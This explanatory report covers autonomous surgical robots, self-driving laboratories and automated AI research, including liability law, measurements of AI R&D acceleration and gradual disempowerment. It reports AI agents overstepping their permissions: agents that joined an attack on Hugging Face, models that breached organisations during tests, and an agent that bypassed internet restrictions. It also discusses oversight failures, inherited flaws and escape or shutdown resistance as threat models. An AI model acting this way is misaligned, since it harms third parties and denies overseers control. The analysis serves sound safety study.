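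British law has not yet changed. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report in late 2027. The medicines regulator has drafted new rules on what device makers must do before selling their products. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that a survey on the draft closed in June 2026.

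China also divides medical devices into three classes, and robots for keyhole surgery are in the highest, so they need approval from the national regulator. China's Civil Code lets a patient injured by a defective device claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from a manufacturer that was at fault. The patient doesn't have to work out whom to sue, but still needs to show a defect.

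### What law covers a self-driving laboratory?

No regulator has to approve a self-driving laboratory as a whole before it starts work. The law mostly regulates the laboratory's parts, its materials and the use of its results.

The robot arms are machines, so in the EU their makers have to meet safety requirements, though often without an outside check. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. But EU machinery law exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, which could include some custom equipment. The AI Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that builds its own experiment-planning software may therefore fall outside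 both sets of AI rules. A company that sells such software for general use probably would not be exempt.

Other laws apply whether or not the laboratory is automated. Employers must protect their workers from dangerous chemicals. Fire codes limit how much solvent a building may store, and laboratories need permission to hold certain dangerous organisms. Separate rules cover the screening of DNA orders. A laboratory that tests patients' samples to guide treatment, as AutoDNA might one day do, must also follow the rules for clinical laboratories.

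These laws control the most dangerous materials fairly well, but they rarely address whether anyone must supervise the work. Worker-protection rules are least useful when the laboratory is empty, because there are no workers to protect but a fire could still spread to a flat upstairs. A simple remedy would be to require a permit for unattended work above a certain level of hazard. The laboratory would have to list the reactions its software may choose and show how the equipment shuts down safely. A laboratory that only mixed harmless proteins would not need a permit.

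If the fire spread, the neighbours could sue the laboratory for negligence. The failure to install an automatic shutdown would be much easier to prove than a hidden flaw in a surgical robot's policy. Some legal systems also impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. The Product Liability Directive leaves in place national rules that make operators liable for damage caused by genetically engineered organisms, some of which don't require the victim to prove fault. The Directive itself would help the neighbours only if a defective product caused the fire. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company next door would have to rely on other law.

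It is harder to sue over a false finding. In the last section, a laboratory wrongly reported that a coating stopped surgical clips from slipping. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so an injured patient could not use the Directive to sue the laboratory. The patient could sue the maker of the clips, because the clips are a product. The maker would struggle to use the development risk defence, because a test on a second instrument would have exposed the error. Product liability therefore gives the clip maker a financial reason to check the finding, even though no law requires the laboratory to check it.

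## Does automating AI research remove a check that could not be restored?

If a hospital withdraws an unsafe surgical robot, surgeons can operate as they did before, and other people can test the findings of a self-driving laboratory. Automated AI research, however, produces a more capable AI system, which can then do more of the research on its successor. If AI systems took over both the research and the checking of it, then after a few generations of AI systems people might be unable to judge the newest one without help from systems built in the same way.

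The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI research that AI systems carry out without needing human intervention. In surgery, this would be called full autonomy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies that have published the most about their progress, claims to have reached it.

### How much of the research does AI do?

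In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic based the figure partly on its own models' ratings of how much Claude had led.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents (AI systems that use software tools to complete tasks) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of what the agents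 wrote was high-level planning. In terms of the four functions used earlier to grade machines, the agents mostly executed tasks, while people selected what to work on.

Agent-hours are also a poor measure of research, because an agent can spend all day on a dead end. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole project, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

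The agents' initial ideas closely resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When a weak experiment was pointed out in review, they added caveats instead of redesigning it. On one of the two questions, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

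The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were grading. Both companies have since released stronger models. The test is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 lacked the judgement to run a project alone, but it does not measure how much they speed up researchers who supply that judgement.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR tried to measure that speed-up from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing, staffing and test scores, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

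The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates in the table come from Lorica and from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
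| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. Its best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive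 for secrecy, but outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate, the most important number in the assessment, and have to rely on METR's judgement.

A change in training methods could also have produced a steeper trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 but thinks they cannot explain why the faster pace has lasted.

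If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
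2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing available for experiments has not sped up, labour must increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour every month. That brings the estimate to about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra considers this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but the agreement is weak support for it. Modest changes to her assumptions would give a very different number, and METR itself treats the polls as very weak evidence.

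Developers have misjudged AI's help before. In a trial from early 2025, those who used AI took 19% longer to finish their tasks. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true savings could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

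An estimate based on code output falls in between. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this would make them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive if they had previously spent half their time coding. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

### A model of the feedback loop

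The idea that AI progress could feed on itself is easier to assess with a simple model. Let C be the capability of the best AI system and E all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The model has two rules:

C = E^r

research effort per year is proportional to C

To double C, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But the systems doing the work are now twice as capable as they were during the previous doubling, so they get through the effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

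2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 4 months | 6.3 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so r would have to fall eventually. People disagree about whether r is above 1 now and how much capability would grow before r fell.

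Among other simplifications, the model treats capability as a single number and r as a constant, and it ignores the months that training takes. Its most doubtful assumption is that AI does all the research and nothing else limits the pace, because experiments need computers. If computing matters as much as labour and its supply is fixed, doubling C would raise effective effort by only a factor of √2, and each doubling would take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 that is 26% longer instead of 11% shorter, and progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

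In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Past discoveries usually make further ones harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady. AI progress would speed up by itself only if better systems added research capacity faster than the problems got harder.

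Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the Epoch index would have to increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI has helped engineers since coding agents appeared suggest an increase of about 9% per point. In the simple model, if C stands for research productivity, these figures correspond to an r of roughly 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, and each doubling would take about 60% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. They think the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

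They list several possible bottlenecks besides computing power, including a shortage of good data and, if AI cannot learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, a shortage of people. The projects that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly because the AI lacked that judgement. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

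Cunningham and colleagues drew on Davidson's earlier work for their model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, given the new evidence, he now thinks gains in capability add more research labour than he had assumed, and that full automation will come sooner. Anthropic's pace doubled without a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

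### How far does the trend extend?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Forecasters who expected slower progress have recently been wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

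A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others is more cautious about dates. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), it tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include senior people at the companies automating AI research as well as critics of those companies.

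In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He compares the forecasts with data on how people at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. One measure is the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time. It grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks had predicted.

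Naam's criticism also applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI, so he has not shown that the doubling at Anthropic is an illusion. A company with enough people to do the messiest tasks could also make faster progress without automating them.

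There is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, fairly good evidence that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. An intelligence explosion would require the rate to keep increasing, and one year of data cannot distinguish that from a single lasting increase.

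### Can people still check the work?

Even if r is below 1, people may find it harder to check research that AI systems do. The argument goes like this:

1. AI produces more code and more experiments than people can read.
2. As the systems improve, more of the work becomes too difficult for people to evaluate, even when they have time.
3. Companies therefore use AI to check AI.
4. A flaw that the checking system shares with the researching system goes unnoticed and passes into the next model.
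5. That model then helps to build and check its own successor.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code now limits Anthropic's pace. If review once took a tenth of a project's time and AI did everything else instantly, the project would still be only ten times as fast. The company could then go faster only by cutting back on review.

Faster progress also leaves less time for each check. Four months of testing a new model for dangerous behaviour is manageable when capability doubles once a year, but by the tenth doubling at r = 1.2, the next model would be ready just as the tests on the last one finished. AISI warns that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what systems can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*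 (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are already becoming harder to measure.

A flaw in one model could be passed on to its successors. Suppose a model writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers. It gives slightly higher marks to confident answers than to honest admissions of doubt, so the successor learns to sound confident. The successor then designs tests for the next model, and those tests also fail to penalise overconfidence. A second AI reviewer may not help. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, both will miss only 4% when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they have the same blind spots. A-Lab had a similar problem when one faulty algorithm judged every new material.

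The last two steps of the argument rest more on reasoning than on measurement, and there are good objections to them. One is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised, and never recommended accepting the agents' papers. The agents failed to respond properly to correct criticism. OpenAI also hopes that an automated researcher could work on safety, which would let checking speed up along with everything else.

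The loss would also not have to be permanent. A company can keep its older models, and if it finds an inherited flaw, it can go back to a version from before the flaw appeared. In this respect AI research is easier to reverse than surgery, since nobody can restore a cut bile duct from a backup. But going back works only if someone notices the flaw, knows roughly when it began and still has the authority and skill to rebuild from there. It would also cost the company months of progress while its competitors continued. The check would be truly beyond restoring if a flawed system had copied itself to computers that its developers did not control, or could prevent them from shutting it down. (The next section deals with people gradually becoming dependent on machines that never resist them.)

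### When agents exceeded their permissions

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had allowed, and the developers' limits on them failed.

The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face mentioned in the section on laboratories. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the company temporarily shut down a service it uses to train models. It then paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

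Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other use of its most capable models with software tools, including training and testing, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal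 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In each case people regained control and could still stop the work, so the check had not disappeared. But it worked late in July, when the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI's monitoring had missed hundreds of agents acting together. None of these agents is known to have interfered with the training of a later model. The damage to OpenAI's research infrastructure is worrying mainly because developers build and test their models on such systems.

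### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to concerns of this kind in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

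*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled during the same months in which its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic therefore wants a global mechanism for a pause that others can verify. Its progress in those months still shows how little a call for restraint achieves without such a mechanism.

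The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, as researchers largely moved their experiments to models without the new restrictions. Such a pause can still be useful if the restricted model is the dangerous one, but giving safety research time to catch up would require a limit on the total computing power used for capability research.

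### Who judges the threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when it needs stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have much better protection against theft of its models and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

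In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much progress was accelerating. In a filing for its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

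The disagreement is a good argument for outside audits, because METR could challenge Anthropic's conclusion only after seeing the company's private data. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey.

But Anthropic invited METR in and decided what METR could publish. A company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September includes external auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. A useful law would also let auditors choose what to examine and give a regulator the evidence the public cannot see. Giving that evidence to a regulator instead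 of publishing it would largely answer McCandlish's worry about handing competitors a road map.

### A safety case for a training run

Safety cases for surgical robots concern a finished machine. An AI system can do damage while its developers are still training it, as the incidents of 2026 showed, so a developer would need a safety case before a large training run starts. It would have to support at least these claims:

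- the agents cannot reach outside systems or change their own training and monitoring;
- if they try, someone will notice in time to prevent serious harm;
- staff can stop the run and return to an earlier version;
- the evidence for all this does not depend on the system under test, or on close relatives of it.

For the first claim, 10,000 test runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate is probably below 0.03%, by the zero-failure formula. A company that started 100,000 agent runs a day could still have up to 30 violations daily. The developer therefore also needs physical limits, such as training computers with no internet connection. The case would also have to be reviewed during training, because the system may gain abilities it lacked when tested. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

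The fourth claim matters most for whether people could restore a lost check. To support it, a developer could keep an older, well-studied model to review newer ones, and have researchers regularly redo a random sample of the AI's work without its help. The sample could be small. If reviewers redid 300 pieces of work and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% contained errors they could recognise. They would still miss errors they could not recognise, which would probably become more numerous as the systems became more capable. A developer that can no longer find people able to redo the work should treat that as a reason to stop training, even if every automated test still passes.

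## Could reliance on autonomous machines gradually weaken human control?

Suppose autonomous surgical robots work well, and hospitals that buy them injure fewer patients. Training surgeons then looks like a waste of money, so medical schools do less of it, and thirty years later nobody can remove a gallbladder by hand. Each decision was reasonable when people made it, and the robots always followed their instructions, but people can no longer do without them and have lost much of their ability to check them.

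One body of work on AI risk argues that losses like this, repeated across society, could end in a permanent loss of human control.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He grades risks by how badly they affect people and how many people they affect, including those not yet born. To count as existential, a harm must be "crushing", meaning that it kills people or permanently ruins their lives, and must affect nearly all future generations.

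| Event | Who is affected | How badly |
|---|---|---|
| A robot cuts one patient's bile duct | One person | Seriously, sometimes fatally |
| A faulty update injures thousands of patients | Many people alive now | Seriously, sometimes fatally |
| Nobody operates by hand any more, but robots do it better | Future generations | Mildly: people lose valued work but live well |
| People permanently lose control of society's direction | Nearly all future generations | Crushingly |

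Only the last event is existential. Losing valued work still matters, because many surgeons and scientists care about their craft as well as its results. But Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* defines a harm as "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways of coping.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the collapse of civilisation. It could happen without any disaster, while people remained alive and even rich. Handing decisions to machines counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking those decisions back.

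The definition of existential catastrophe is not fully settled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether it should be defined as a loss of potential or of expected value. The choice matters here because a society that could take back control from machines, but almost certainly never will, has kept its potential while losing much of its expected value.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

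Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system seeking power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence institutions through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also influence them because institutions cannot run without human work.
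3. As machines replace that work, both forms of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads between institutions. A company that grows rich from automation can spend the money on changing the law.
6. If many institutions drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet basic needs.

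The claim about human work is the least obvious. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If machines did their work, the government could ignore people much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less answerable to them. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a responsive democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived.

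People might go along with the change because of competition, since a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Skills can also disappear before machines are ready to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects robots to take over surgery in fifteen years has a good reason to choose another career now, even if they never do.

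Kulveit and colleagues examine the economy, culture and the state. They mention research as a parallel case without developing it, and hospitals are not among their main examples.

### Do the steps hold in surgery?

Hospitals need surgeons, and a surgeon can refuse to perform an operation that the patient doesn't need. Where hospitals earn money for each operation, that refusal protects patients from the incentive to operate unnecessarily. A robot that operated on everyone the hospital scheduled would remove this protection, and the hospital could then perform more unnecessary operations.

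But hospitals also need patients, and machines don't replace them. Even if surgery is automated, patients can still go elsewhere, sue or complain to a regulator, and they usually find out when an operation has harmed them. Insurers and governments that pay for operations still have their own reasons to object to unnecessary ones.

That would change only if people lost their income or political influence for other reasons. For example, a government that no longer needed healthy workers would have one less reason to pay for their operations. Gradual disempowerment is therefore much more likely to harm surgical care than to be caused by it.

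Human control could start to weaken while surgeons are still supervising the robots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. Suppose surgeons at one hospital approve thirty robot plans a day with a glance, while surgeons at another study ten plans carefully. If the first hospital is cheaper and its results look as good, it will attract more business, and the careful surgeons will have to spend less time on each plan, though they would still officially supervise every operation.

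### Do they hold in science?

More of the steps hold in science than in surgery, because the public is less able to check scientific work. A patient can tell that an operation went badly, but few people can tell whether a published finding is true. Most rely on other scientists to judge it, and machines could replace those scientists too. In the opinion article *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) warns that people could lose control over what counts as science.

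Machines could also exploit bad incentives in science. Universities and funders often reward researchers for how many papers they publish, and an automated laboratory could produce a great many.

Experiments can catch some mistakes made by AI systems. A drug that doesn't work will fail in a well-run trial, whoever or whatever discovered it. But no experiment would reveal a poor choice of research questions. If AI systems both wrote and scored grant applications, research could drift towards questions that are easy to automate.

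Le Cong, the Stanford researcher quoted earlier, wants people to set the objectives and constraints and interpret the results while AI carries out the experiments. In the university laboratory he describes to GEN, a lead scientist works with trainees, and machines do much of the hands-on work. This keeps people in charge for now, but trainees who do little bench work may never learn to recognise a suspicious result.

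Problems in science also spread more easily to other institutions. Regulators use research to decide whether a surgical robot is safe, so losing independent scientists would weaken oversight of hospitals too. Automated AI research has the widest effects because it produces better replacements for people in every other field.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. People react to what they expect a technology to do, often before it has done it.

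He is right about surgery. A few well-publicised deaths could turn patients against a robot within weeks, and surgeons have professional bodies that would fight for their role. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They doubt that such measures would last, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. Opposition will also be weakest where results keep improving while people lose their skills unnoticed, because there will be little visible harm to object to.

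The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more general contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its effects to arrive slowly, as those of earlier technologies did. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products and from their spread through society, and he stresses the big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

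Surgery fits this description well. The STAR robot stitched a live pig's bowel in 2022, but autonomous suturing is still a research project. Automated AI research fits it badly because a company that uses its own model to write its own code doesn't need customers or approval from a hospital committee or regulator, which removes most of the usual delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters. The much stronger models of 2026 therefore do not refute their case, but evidence that organisations were quickly handing over control and could not take it back would count against it.

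*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. This is a good point, especially here, because gradual disempowerment is itself slow. Both sides can agree that hospitals will take decades to adopt autonomous robots while disagreeing about whether people will still be necessary and in charge by then.

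Some readers accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of safety. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the two reply that restricting who can have AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A favourable reviewer on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars, adds that their argument does not count against laws on harms that AI is already causing. Someone who considers AI a normal technology could therefore still want strict approval rules for surgical robots and want hospitals to keep surgeons in practice as a form of resilience.

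### One bad update in 1,000 hospitals

Replacing many surgeons with one piece of software changes how injuries are distributed, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each remove 100 gallbladders a year, and each has a 1% chance of picking up a bad habit that injures 5% of their patients that year. In a typical year about ten surgeons do, injuring about 50 patients between them.

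Now imagine that 1,000 hospitals use robots running one policy to do the same operations. Each year there is a 1% chance of a bad update that makes every robot injure 5% of its patients. On average, 99 years out of 100 pass without any injuries of this kind, but in the other year the robots injure 5,000 patients if nobody notices the fault. The average is still 50 injuries a year, but they come all at once because the robots' failures are correlated.

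On the first day, the update would injure about 14 patients in different hospitals, and each hospital would take its own case for bad luck. A national registry could spot the pattern because it would normally record fewer than one such injury a day, although some duct injuries take days to show. Once the manufacturer found the fault, it could correct every robot at once, which nobody can do with surgeons' habits.

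Hospitals' reliance on ordinary software has already disrupted surgery. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The company withdrew the update within two hours, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Manufacturers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few hospitals first. Ten hospitals would do 60 operations in about three weeks, and if none caused an injury, a 5% injury rate would be unlikely. A smaller fault, such as one that doubled the usual 0.23% rate, would probably go unnoticed. Hospitals could also buy robots from different companies, but this helps less if those companies trained their robots on the same recordings.

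### When is lost oversight hard to restore?

Correlated failure is much worse if nobody can operate while the robots are out of use. The table shows how many extra injuries might result from keeping some surgeons in practice. It assumes that 10,000 American surgeons each remove 80 gallbladders a year and that robots would halve the 0.23% injury rate. It also assumes that, if the robots failed, each practising surgeon could train one more every five years, so the number of surgeons would double in five years. Apart from the injury rate and the total number of operations, these figures are invented.

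| Operations still done by hand | Surgeons in practice | Extra injuries a year | Time to rebuild the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 460 | 5 years |
| 25% | 2,500 | 230 | 10 years |
| 5% | 500 | 46 | About 22 years |
| None | 0 | 0 | Nobody left to teach |

In practice, surgeons would recover the lost skill faster if those who still did other operations by hand could learn this one quickly, and more slowly if robots had taken over those operations too. Either way, the loss stays reversible for a long time, then becomes very hard to reverse when the last experienced teachers retire.

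The shift to keyhole surgery is a partial precedent for the loss of skill that autonomous robots might cause. Since keyhole surgery replaced most open gallbladder removals in the 1990s, trainees have had much less practice at the open operation. Surgeons rarely perform it now, but still need it for some of the most difficult cases. They have not lost the skill entirely, because they use similar techniques in other abdominal operations. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether AI weakens doctors' skills, and they lasted a few years at most, so they cannot show what happens over a generation.

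A laboratory faces the same problem when none of its staff can still repeat an experiment by hand. The United States once lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because the producers had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. A self-driving laboratory would leave better records, but a person may not be able to work out from a log of a robot's movements how to get the same result with different equipment. In the protein study, Ginkgo's staff remade the best recipes by hand in tubes. Doing this routinely could preserve a laboratory's manual skills.

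Returning to human workers could become too expensive even while people still have the skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace workers with AI get visible savings at once but build up "capability debt", a loss of the human ability to maintain and govern their systems. Its evidence comes mainly from software development, where AI's output still depends heavily on human judgement. Hospitals have not yet used autonomous robots long enough to measure the cost of giving them up. That cost would probably be high for a hospital acting alone, because it would have to pay surgeons' salaries that its competitors no longer paid. A government could share the cost by funding a reserve of practising surgeons.

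### Is autonomous surgery itself an existential concern?

Surgeons perform roughly 300 million operations a year worldwide. Suppose robots did all of them using the same policy, and an update killed every patient for a week before anyone stopped it. Nearly 6 million people would die, making it one of the worst disasters in history. But that is less than 0.1% of humanity, and the survivors could switch the robots off. Even this extreme case would not be existential by Bostrom's definition, because a surgical robot can harm only the patient in front of it.

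Sienicki and Sienicki examine what an AI system would need to cause such a catastrophe by itself, including broad access to the outside world, the ability to persist and strategic competence. SRT-H has none of these. It controls a few instruments, carries out a fixed sequence of tasks and stops when someone cuts the power.

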